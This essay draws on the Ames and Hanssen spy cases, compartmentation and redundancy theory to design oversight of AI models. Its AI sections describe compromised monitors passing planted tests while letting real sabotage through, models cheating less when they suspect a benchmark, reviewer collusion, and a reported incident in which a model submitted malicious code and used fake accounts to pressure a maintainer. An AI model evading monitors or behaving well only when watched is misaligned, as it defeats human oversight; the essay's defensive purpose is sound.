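On 2 May 1986, a year after he began selling secrets, Aldrich Ames took his first polygraph in ten years, a routine test before his posting to Rome. He later said he had been "tremendously worried". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he reacted consistently when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever asked him to work for it, or "pitched" him. Ames said that the Soviets were out there somewhere and people like him worried about them. When the examiner pressed him, he said that he had helped to pitch potential sources himself, that the Soviets might know of him through a recent defector, and that someone might pitch him in Rome. The examiner decided that Ames had now voiced his worries, repeated the questions and passed him.

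FBI specialists who looked at the charts in June 1993 thought the examiner had never resolved this reaction. They also saw signs of deception when Ames answered questions about disclosing classified material. But by then the FBI was investigating Ames as a probable spy, so its reading is weaker evidence than a reading by someone who didn't know whose charts they were.

By late 1990 CIA investigators wanted to polygraph Ames again because of his unexplained money. To avoid alerting him, they waited for his next five-yearly test, in April 1991, and kept it looking routine. The examiner and the supervisor knew there was some question about his wealth, but neither could later recall seeing the memo that set out the evidence. The CIA had also interviewed his colleagues, one of whom said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. The results went to the Office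 of Security on the day of the test, and no rule required anyone to show them to the examiner.

Before the test, Ames volunteered that he had money from his mother-in-law, property in Colombia and a few lucrative investments. The examiner then asked the standard question of whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames could truthfully say no, because the KGB's money had ended his financial difficulties, and he showed no reaction. He had also prepared for a harder question, which nobody asked, with a notarised letter presenting his house as a gift from his mother-in-law.

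Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours he was still reacting, so the examiner stopped and marked the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner repeated it, and Ames passed. The first examiner noted that Ames was probably not a spy, but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

Retesting people who fail would help most if the errors in the two tests were independent. Requiring two failures under the strict threshold would then reduce the number of loyal people flagged from 1,598 to about 256, while the number of spies flagged would fall only from 8 to between 6 and 7. But the same person is likely to react in similar ways each time, and practice may make the test easier to beat. Ames said that passing in 1986 had given him confidence and made him less anxious. The KGB never trained him to beat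 the test and only told him to relax.

Several current and former polygraph examiners later argued that both sets of charts were invalid because the people who tested Ames had been too friendly to make him afraid of getting caught. This may be true, but it is a weak defence of the method. If a friendly manner is enough to invalidate a test, an agency that gives thousands of tests will get many invalid results.

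The investigators took the 1991 pass and the background check as "a clean bill of health", and that autumn they put the case on hold. Suppose they had thought there was a 20% chance that Ames was the mole. A pass on the strict test in the table would have lowered that to about 6%, but a pass on the lenient one only to about 17%. Ames had passed only on his second attempt, and the investigators had no good way of knowing which of the two tests was closer to the one he took.

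### The tests Hanssen never took

Robert Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random tests. The bureau's most senior leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

The worry that polygraphs would implicate innocent employees was reasonable. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered severely. But the FBI also neglected checks that would have accused far fewer innocent people. It never asked Hanssen for a detailed financial disclosure. It reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996, and under its system the main investigators had no access to employees' credit reports and did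 not interview the employee.

After his arrest, the FBI made a polygraph part of its five-yearly background checks, and by June 2003 it had added random tests. In its review of the case, the inspector general's office wrote as if Hanssen would certainly have failed a polygraph. The National Research Council thought that three tests over 15 years, of the kind the FBI was using by then, would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage. If each test had a 20% chance of catching him, and the results were independent, the chance of passing all three would have been:

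0.8³ ≈ 51%

The true figure would probably have been higher, because Ames's experience suggests that each pass makes the next easier. If Hanssen had failed, he would have been one of many employees who failed, nearly all of them loyal.

### Deterrence and admissions

A test that is bad at catching spies may still discourage people from spying. Ames said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Hanssen said he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, though he thought meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him most.

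Convicted spies have an interest in blaming lax security, so these statements are not strong evidence. Ames's is fairly believable, since he had gone nine years without a polygraph when he decided to spy. But once he had started, the prospect of a polygraph frightened him but didn't stop him, and passing it encouraged him. Deterrence probably works best on people who haven't yet done anything they need to hide.

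How well a loyalty test deters people depends partly on what they believe about it. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably did deter some people, but found hardly any research on the question. It warned that the effect would be much weaker if employees knew that nobody ever failed. An agency might therefore want its staff to think the polygraph is very accurate, but if its security officers believe this too, they may relax other precautions.

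The other main argument for polygraphs is that people admit things during them. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 because of damaging admissions he made in a polygraph examination. This kept him out of its Moscow station, but he took revenge by selling what he already knew. Officials at several agencies told the National Research Council that polygraphs uncovered far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. The Council couldn't tell whether this was because the machine detected lies or because people thought it did. The difference hardly matters for getting admissions, but it does matter for catching a spy who admits nothing.

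The admissions can also mislead investigators. The CIA officer whose heavy spending turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance had a long history of difficult polygraphs and embarrassing admissions. None of the admissions concerned security, but the CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations.

### Adding independent evidence

The National Research Council concluded that agencies which insist on polygraph screening should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Congress told the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme in light of this report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the programme to ending it.

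Further investigation helps because each result provides the base rate for the next step. Take the 1,606 people who failed the strict test, and suppose investigators check all of them for unexplained money. If half of the spies have some, but only 1% of the loyal employees do, the check finds 4 spies and about 16 loyal people:

4 / (4 + 16) = 20%

The chance that a person is a spy has risen from 0.5% to 20%. The investigators next look for unreported meetings with foreign officials. If they find such meetings for half of the remaining spies and 2% of the remaining loyal people, the chance that someone who had these meetings is a spy is about 86%.

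But only two of the original ten spies have failed every check. Two passed the polygraph, four had no unexplained money, and two had no unreported meetings that anyone could find. A series of checks helps avoid accusing innocent people, but it will miss most of the spies if the agency stops investigating anyone who passes a single check.

Starting with other evidence and using the polygraph later can work better. The joint CIA and FBI team did this in 1991. It had a list of 198 people with access to the lost cases, and it decided to test those who were still employed and had not taken a polygraph since 1985. If exactly one of the 198 was a mole and all of them took the strict test, the chance that someone who failed was the mole would be about 2.5%. That is five times as high as in general screening, but more than 30 innocent people would still be under suspicion.

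The difference is much larger when the other evidence is stronger. The Council gives the example of a test that catches half of all liars. If other evidence already puts a suspect's chance of guilt at 50%, failing this test raises it to 81%. If an agency uses the same test to screen a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, someone who fails has only a 0.4% chance of being guilty.

This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An examiner who knows about a suspect's money may see deception in an innocent person's chart, and the Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty. But an examiner who knows nothing can't ask the right questions, as happened with Ames. CIA officials later agreed that they should have finished the background check first and used it in the polygraph. An agency could let an informed examiner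 ask the questions and have someone unfamiliar with the case read the charts.

### Tests that an AI model recognises

AI developers test loyalty mostly by watching what a model does. They put it in an invented situation where it could cheat, deceive or cause damage, and see whether it does. An obvious way to test a monitor is to plant a dangerous action in the work it reviews and see whether the monitor reports it. A compromised monitor could pass by reporting everything that looked planted and letting real sabotage through.

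Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in December 2026 that models were becoming harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

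This makes good behavior in those tests less reassuring. But a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and it may act as it would have anyway. The result is not evidence that the model is disloyal. It also doesn't show how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If the model also suspects a test in 96% of real sessions, it can't tell tests from real work, and it may behave well everywhere for the reason Ames gave about polygraphs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real sessions, a disloyal version could misbehave in the other 95% with little fear of being tested.

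Suppose a disloyal model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and misbehaves in half of the others. If it recognised none, its chance of passing ten independent tests would be about 0.1%. If it recognised 96% of them, it would misbehave in only 2% of tests, and its chance of passing all ten would be:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Since a loyal model would presumably pass all ten, the developer would have learned very little.

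Anthropic reports a different measure in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document it published with the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's figures. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so we can't infer that awareness made no difference in the remaining cases.

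Cheema's main complaint is that the card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which predates Mythos 5.2, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

One way to measure the effect is to change only what the model knows about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test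 also differs from letting it work that out. But a developer who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network and access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

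AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test can't be the whole explanation. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. In 1986, the CIA's examiner too readily accepted Ames's explanation for a suspicious reaction, and an evaluator who accepts "I thought it was a simulation" may be making the same mistake.

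Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of the test. Either could produce good behavior in the exercise, so repeating the exercise won't settle the question.

A developer could learn more by building tests from real work. It could take a recorded session, replace one harmless action with sabotage, and give the result to a copy of the monitor. It should also include unaltered sessions to measure how often the copy wrongly suspects a test. The CIA kept Ames's polygraph looking routine by leaving out the most important questions, but a developer can disguise a test and still include the sabotage the monitor should catch.

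A monitor that misses the planted sabotage has probably just made a mistake, because honest monitors also miss things and compromised ones are presumably rare. To check, the developer can give fresh copies of the monitor the same session hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and see whether the misses are random or depend on a particular signal. Unlike Ames in 1991, a fresh copy doesn't remember passing an earlier test.

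## Limiting what any one overseer knows

Loyalty tests miss some spies, so intelligence services also limit how much any one spy can give away. They use compartmentation, dividing secrets so that each person sees only what the job requires. This can limit the damage even from a traitor nobody suspects.

### How services divide secrets

The basic rule is the "need to know". Every FBI employee has a top secret clearance, for example, but nobody needs to know about every investigation. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) describes how the FBI's computerised case system, introduced in 1995, applied this rule. An agent could restrict a case to a list of named people or to the field office where it began. The system automatically restricted cases involving human sources to a named list. If someone without access searched for certain cases,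 such as those about foreign counterintelligence sources, the system showed nothing and silently alerted the agent in charge.

Some units kept separate files. One engineering unit recorded in the system only that a report existed, and anyone who wanted to read it had to ask for a paper copy.

Services also hide a source's identity from the people who use his reports. A report typically carries a code name or a vague description, and few officers can open the file that contains his real name. This protects the source from a spy among the readers, but the readers then depend on his handlers to tell them whether he can be trusted. That is why readers of the CIA's tainted Soviet reports couldn't tell that a warning was missing.

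### What division saves and costs

Suppose a service has 120 secrets and one undiscovered traitor. If it splits the secrets evenly into k compartments and he works in one of them, he can betray 120/k. But the compartments sometimes need each other's information, so for each pair somebody has to decide what may pass between them. The number of pairs is:

k × (k − 1) / 2

Dividing information among k compartments also has a hidden drawback, which is that it can separate related clues. Two clues may mean much more together than separately, but if they turn up at random, the chance that both fall in the same compartment is only about 1/k.

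| Compartments | Secrets one traitor can betray | Links between pairs | Chance that two clues fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 60 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 17% |
| 12 | 10 | 66 | 8% |

Splitting the secrets into two compartments protects 60 of them from a compromised overseer and requires one link between compartments. Going from 6 compartments to 12 protects only 10 more, requires 51 more links, and halves the chance that two clues land in the same compartment, where one overseer could connect them. For three clues, that chance drops from about 1 in 36 to 1 in 144.

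A service that divides its work by country or by source keeps most related facts about ordinary targets together, so those clues are not scattered at random, as the calculation assumes. The calculation fits better when nobody planned for the problem, as with a spy in the service's own ranks. Much of the evidence against Aldrich Ames, for example, was split between the FBI, the CIA and the Treasury, and nobody put it together until 1992.

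The model also assumes that everyone works in a single compartment. Suppose instead that five of the service's 100 employees see everything, and that the traitor is equally likely to be any of the 100. With 12 compartments, the expected loss is:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 120 = 15.5 secrets

Those five people account for 6 of the expected loss of 15.5. Even if the service gave every secret its own compartment, the expected loss would still be about 7, and they would account for nearly all of it.

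Some jobs with broad access look unimportant. In the early 1980s Robert Hanssen worked in the FBI's Budget Unit, which received sensitive information from the whole Intelligence Division because it had to justify the division's spending to Congress. Ames once sat on a promotion panel, which gave him the names and personnel records of every CIA operations officer at one grade. A traitor may also seek out such a job. Hanssen told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that he found a job in the Soviet Analytical Unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because of its broad access. Overseers are a particular problem because checking the work of several compartments usually requires access to all of them.

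### The CIA's limits of January 1986

By January 1986 the CIA knew it was losing its Soviet sources, but not why. The Soviet division responded with what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls "draconian measures". It greatly reduced the number of people who could learn about new sources, and limited messages from the field to the few officers working on each operation. These limits made sense whether the cause was a mole or a tapped line.

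The division's new Soviet cases then appeared to survive, but late in 1987 the CIA learned that the Soviets had arrested three more sources, all recruited before 1985. This contrast suggests that the limits helped. However, Edward Lee Howard had also fled, and Ames had begun full-time language training in October 1985 and left for Rome the following July, so he would have heard less about new cases anyway. It was also hard to know whether a case had really survived. In January 1987 the division's head of counterintelligence wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was producing anything worthwhile, and a source who stays free but reports little may be under KGB control.

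Several years later, some people at the CIA apparently concluded from the surviving cases that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem. This was a mistake, because the limits were meant to let new cases survive even if there was a mole. If the limits worked, new cases were about as likely to survive with a mole as without one, so their survival was almost no evidence of whether he was still there. Compartmentation can therefore hide a traitor by preventing the losses that would lead investigators to him.

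Ames's own words are better evidence. After he moved to the CIA's Counternarcotics Center in December 1991, he wrote to his handlers, "My lack of access frustrates me", and said it had been easier simply to hand over cables. But the CIA made no deliberate effort to limit what he saw there. It kept its suspicions so secret that his supervisors did not learn he was under investigation until shortly before the FBI took up the case in earnest, which made it harder to protect the agency's other secrets. In the autumn of 1993, a change to the computer system gave him access to more classified files, which he copied onto disks. The FBI arrested him before he could deliver them.

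### The FBI's open files

Hanssen learned the identities of some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources before he worked in counterintelligence. While on a criminal squad in New York in the late 1970s, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in the office's closed file room, where nobody restricted or monitored access.

The case system was meant to be safer, and its restrictions seem to have worked when people used them properly, but many didn't know how. One FBI specialist estimated that half the agents she supported had never heard of the restrictions. When she told them, they asked her to restrict about half of their cases. The FBI later found that about 500 of the documents Hanssen had opened should have been more tightly restricted. Much of the rest was open to most of the bureau. He apparently never had to hack into a file, and as a headquarters supervisor he could also read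 cases that were supposedly limited to one field office.

Restricting a document didn't always protect its contents. The same document could be in both a restricted case file and an open administrative one. Restricted documents often had an unrestricted summary, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing". The FBI's spy hunters generally kept their files off the system, but when they sent a lead to a field office, new agents who didn't know this uploaded the information without restricting it. Mistakes like this put many documents from the search for the mole into the system, where Hanssen found them.

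The FBI's New York office had been suspicious of the system from the start. When the office tested a pilot version in 1995, it gave an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an ordinary user's rights and asked the intern to look for weaknesses. The intern opened several restricted files in an afternoon. After that, the office generally refused to upload some kinds of national security information. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs reports that Hanssen compromised many sources of the Russian units in Washington but endangered only two of New York's, both because information the office had sent out on paper ended up in the system.

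This is probably the best comparison in the record, and it favours restriction. It is imperfect because Hanssen knew Washington's programmes well enough to search for them skilfully, and the commission doesn't say how many sources each office had. New York's caution also had drawbacks. Other offices couldn't find information that might have helped their investigations, and some counterespionage staff set up private databases, which the FBI's security officers did not supervise.

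### Clues that nobody connected

In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission was more worried about information that agencies had failed to share. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, a future hijacker. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, the agency that held the information distributed it only through a restricted channel or could not share it when asked.

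The 9/11 Commission's main objection was that a need-to-know rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information. This is reasonable for a known source or a planned operation, but much less so for an undiscovered plot. According to the commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, officials in early 2001 received frequent but fragmentary threat reports, and agencies tightly restricted access to the more highly classified ones. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, since they could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

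Some of these barriers had purposes other than stopping spies. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Justice Department memos from 1995 for the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The commission's staff called this an oversimplification in a study described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Wall* (2009). The wall was largely about the legal limits on using intelligence wiretaps in criminal cases, so its failures are only indirect evidence about compartmentation.

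The separation between the CIA and the FBI is more relevant, because it slowed both agencies' searches for moles. From 1986 to 1988 the CIA gave the FBI detailed summaries of its losses but did not open its operational files, which was normal practice unless there was evidence of a particular mole. After a joint conference in December 1986, one CIA participant wrote that the agency had to decide how far to open up to the FBI. The agencies did not draw up a joint list of suspects until 1991, and Ames was on it within months. Later, in the search for Hanssen, the FBI failed to keep the CIA informed about spies outside the CIA, such as the FBI agent Earl Pitts. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that this undermined the search.

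But opening the files earlier would have been risky, because Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit at FBI headquarters in August 1987, and anything the CIA shared with the bureau's Soviet specialists might well have reached him. A small joint team like the one formed in 1991 would have been safer than general access, and the agencies could have set one up five years earlier.

### Opening up and closing again

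In October 2001, eight months after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI removed many of the restrictions in its case system because they had slowed the investigation of the September 11 attacks. John Collingwood, an FBI assistant director, said in Fox News' *U.S. Security Study* that the bureau feared missing a sign of another attack and knew no way to avoid missing one except by "making everything available".

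Nineteen types of case, including international terrorism, lost their automatic protection. Agents had less than a day to get an assistant director's permission to keep a case restricted. The files on informants stayed closed, but some other files containing their information probably did not. The FBI's security staff had almost no say in the decision, which was practically impossible to reverse once people could read the files.

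The 9/11 Commission later proposed that each report begin with the information, in a form that many people could read, and leave out how the agency had obtained it. Readers could ask for more, and the system would record every request. People could then find clues they didn't know they needed without learning who the sources were. The records would help catch spies only if somebody read them promptly. Senser (2002), then the FBI's security chief, told the Senate that agents on the most sensitive cases had begun checking every 90 days who had opened their files. He thought this was an excellent start but still inadequate.

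The government was quicker to share information than to monitor who was reading it. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a Defense Department network for material classified up to secret. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and nearly half a million battlefield reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published most of them. No alarm stopped the copying, and investigators identified Manning because she had confided in an online acquaintance, who reported her. The older practice of separating material by classification level still limited the damage. The network didn't carry top secret material, so none of the cables was top secret.

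The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to improve their protection against insider threats. Less than two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists many top secret documents. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that can give someone access to many people's files that they have no need to read. The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive administrative work, and its director announced plans to cut the number of system administrators by about 90%. Manning and Snowden said they wanted to inform the public, and no one has shown that either was a foreign agent. But a mole with the same access could have taken the same files, and might have kept taking files for years.

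### Dividing the work of AI overseers

An AI developer can begin by limiting what a reviewing model can do. A model that checks code needs to read the proposed change and the code around it. It doesn't need passwords, internet access or the ability to edit logs. Removing these makes the reviewer only slightly worse at finding problems, and limits what anyone who hijacks it can do. The restrictions should apply automatically, because many FBI agents never used restrictions that were optional. Permissions should also expire when a task ends.

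The developer can use separate reviewers for separate stages. One might check training data, another code changes and a third the settings of the finished system. A compromised reviewer could then approve bad work only at its own stage, and the others might still catch the consequences, provided they don't share its flaw. But the tools that distribute the work and store the logs, and the people who manage the accounts, may have access to every stage. The developer should include them when it estimates how much damage one compromise could do.

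A developer should give a working model the rules it has to follow, but withhold exactly what triggers an alarm and which cases are tests. These details can leak the way the FBI's files did. An employee might put them on an internal website that AI agents can search, or a restricted file might have a title that reveals its contents. Silent alerts like the FBI's would help, because a model that searched for the alarm rules would find nothing and the developer would learn of the search. Secrecy is also dangerous, as it was when James Angleton kept his evidence from critics, so someone outside the monitoring team should be able to examine all the rules.

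The developer should also plan for emergencies. After a serious incident, it will face pressure to open everything, as the FBI did in 2001. It would be better to decide in advance which investigators will get wider access, record what they open, and end that access automatically after a few days.

The main drawback is that a reviewer who sees only fragments can miss harm spread across many small steps. Suppose one project in 1,000 involves sabotage, and the sabotage takes six steps, each of which is three times as likely in sabotage as in honest work. A reviewer who sees one step should put the chance of sabotage at about 0.3%. If the steps are independent evidence, a reviewer who sees all six should put it at:

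3⁶ / (3⁶ + 999) = 729 / 1,728 ≈ 42%

If six reviewers each saw only one step, they would probably all approve what they saw, and none of them would have made a mistake. Anthropic accepted a milder version of this problem when it hid the working model's explanations from the monitor in Claude Code.

Assigning every step of a project to one reviewer would help catch harm spread across those steps, but that reviewer would have more to betray and could still miss harm spread across several projects. To catch that harm, the developer could follow the 9/11 Commission's idea and give another reviewer a brief record of every step in every project, showing what changed, where and at whose request, but not the contents. An ordinary program should compile these records from the logs, since a compromised reviewer could leave things out. The second reviewer would see the overall pattern of activity and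 learn few secrets, but would miss any sabotage that shows only in the contents.

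## Adding independent reviewers and tools

Dividing secrets limits what a compromised overseer can betray, but it often leaves that overseer working alone. If a second officer had always been present when Aldrich Ames questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, Ames would have found it much harder to leave anything out of the record.

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out a sensitive task together, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Separation of duties gives different parts of a job to different people, so the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. The CIA ignored this principle when it let Ames meet a Soviet diplomat for lunches and write the only reports of them.

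Neither arrangement works if the second person doesn't understand the task. For example, someone sitting beside a system administrator can't check the work without understanding the commands on the screen.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers is compromised with probability p, and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0, learning that one is compromised says nothing about the other. If r is 1, either both are compromised or neither is. The chance that both are compromised is:

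p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5% and no correlation, this is 0.25%, so the second reviewer makes the organisation 20 times safer. With a correlation of 0.3 it is:

0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.7%

The organisation is now only three times safer, because if the first reviewer is compromised, the chance that the second one is too has risen from 5% to about 34%.

Correlated failure means that several checks tend to fail together for the same reason. Among spies, that reason is often friendship. Hans Clemens had served with Heinz Felfe in the Nazi security service and was already working for the KGB when he helped Felfe get into Gehlen's organisation. Royden lists Clemens, too, among the spies whom Michał Goleniewski exposed. The BND would have gained nothing by asking Clemens to check Felfe's work, nor would the British by asking Guy Burgess to check the work of his friend Kim Philby.

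### Who can raise the alarm

An organisation with three reviewers has to decide how many must object before it stops an action. The table assumes that each loyal reviewer catches 80% of sabotage and wrongly flags 5% of harmless work, and that their mistakes are independent. The last column also assumes that one reviewer is compromised and never objects to sabotage.

| Who must object | Harmless work flagged | Sabotage caught, all loyal | Sabotage caught, one compromised |
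|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 99% | 96% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 90% | 64% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% | 0% |

Letting any reviewer raise the alarm gives the best protection against a traitor, but it nearly triples the false alarms:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

That means about 1,430 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 500. It also lets a compromised reviewer do harm by objecting so often that people stop listening, as they did with Ludwig Albert at the BND.

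These figures also change if the reviewers' errors are correlated. Three reviewers who tend to flag the same harmless work will have a combined false alarm rate below 14%, but they will probably also miss the same sabotage.

### Reviewers who tell different stories

Counting objections works only if everybody sees the same objections. A compromised reviewer might tell one colleague that it approved an action and another that it objected. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many participants a group needs to cope with such conflicting reports. In their example, generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger, and a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

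Three generals can't reliably coordinate an attack or retreat if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant is loyal too and really did hear "retreat". The same reasoning makes him retreat while the first lieutenant attacks.

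A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what he heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant still has the commander's order and the other honest lieutenant's report to outvote him. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision. In general, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members, or four for one traitor and seven for two.

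This result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that he can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that nobody can prove a lieutenant has misreported an order. If the generals have signatures nobody can forge, a lieutenant can show the others the signed order he received, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Signing a message takes a computer little work, so an AI developer should have every reviewer sign its verdicts. If a trustworthy program then collects and counts them, 2f + 1 reviewers are enough for the loyal ones to outvote f traitors, though the developer then has to check that program too.

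The mathematics only guarantees that the loyal members agree. If somebody has fooled all of them, they will agree on a mistake. The mathematics also assumes a maximum number of traitors. If each of four reviewers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there is about a 1.4% chance that two or more are compromised. If a single flaw would compromise all four, there is a 5% chance that none are loyal.

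### When the reviewer sides with the worker

A reviewer can be honest when appointed and later collude with the people it checks. The economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem in 1986. An earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), explains it with a factory that has an owner, an inspector and a worker. The owner can't see how carefully the worker works, but the inspector can find out by counting the faulty pieces in a sample of the worker's output.

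If the owner could see every payment between the worker and the inspector, he could give the inspector a fixed wage. The inspector would then have no reason to lie, and the owner could base the worker's pay on the inspector's reports. But the worker may secretly reward the inspector for overlooking faults. In the simplest case, where the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, the two always gain by hiding faults and sharing the proceeds, so the inspector is useless. The owner does better if he later observes something related to true quality, such as customers' complaints, and makes the inspector's pay depend on it.

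In the 1986 version, the inspector can hide evidence but can't invent it. The owner can then prevent collusion by paying the inspector at least as much for reporting a fault as the worker would pay to conceal it. If a bad report costs the worker $1,000, the bonus has to be about $1,000. Such a bonus would be dangerous in a mole hunt, where much of the evidence is opinion, because the hunters could earn it by accusing innocent colleagues.

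The secret reward is usually a favour rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French state tobacco company mostly took their employees' side and gave their superiors unreliable information. People exchange favours more easily when they expect to work together for years, which helps explain why organisations use outside auditors and move officials around. For an intelligence service, though, moving people around has a serious drawback, because each transfer gives an officer access to new secrets. Ames and Robert Hanssen both learned a great deal that way.

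AI models can have a shared interest without exchanging anything. If a developer rewards both the working model and its reviewer when a task is finished, both gain when the reviewer approves the work. The developer should reward the reviewer for something else, such as catching planted sabotage or approving code that still looks sound months later.

### When extra guards make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

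Extra guards can fail in the same way as the existing ones, or cause a new failure because any of them might be working for the enemy. If one recruit in 100 is disloyal, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one disloyal guard, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. How much this matters depends on what one guard can do alone, since disloyal guards are disastrous if they hold the keys but mostly a nuisance if they can only raise an alarm.

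Guards may also shirk, because each expects the others to notice anything wrong. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 90% of sabotage. If the organisation adds a second, and each relaxes until it catches only 65%, together they catch:

1 − 0.35² ≈ 88%

The organisation has paid for another reviewer and is slightly worse off. Finally, managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

How often this happens is much less clear. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. But a simulation built on those hypotheses can only show that they make sense together. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* added other ways that enlarging a guard force can do harm, such as making guards feel less valued, and cited interviews suggesting that this had happened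 at some American nuclear plants. Bunn also pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding more would bring no substantial benefit. That seems right, and Sagan acknowledged it too.

An AI developer can measure shirking directly by giving human reviewers the same mixture of harmless work and planted sabotage, telling half of them that a monitor has already approved everything, and comparing how much of the sabotage each half catches. It could run the same test on AI reviewers by changing one line of their instructions.

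### A source the agents could not touch

During the Second World War, the British identified nearly all the German agents in Britain. They quietly arrested the ones they couldn't trust and used many of the others to send false reports to Germany in the Double Cross operation. To do this well, they needed to know whether the Germans believed the reports. The agents were a poor source for this because some might have secretly warned their German handlers, and even those loyal to Britain knew only what the handlers chose to tell them.

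British codebreakers could answer that question because they could eventually read most of Germany's wireless messages. According to Royden, the agents' own radio messages helped them do so. The British could see what German officers said to each other about the agents. This was a very good check because the agents had no influence over it and the Germans didn't know it existed.

The Germans had no such check on the British. They could compare one agent's reports with another's, but the British were writing both, so ten agents who agreed provided little more evidence than one.

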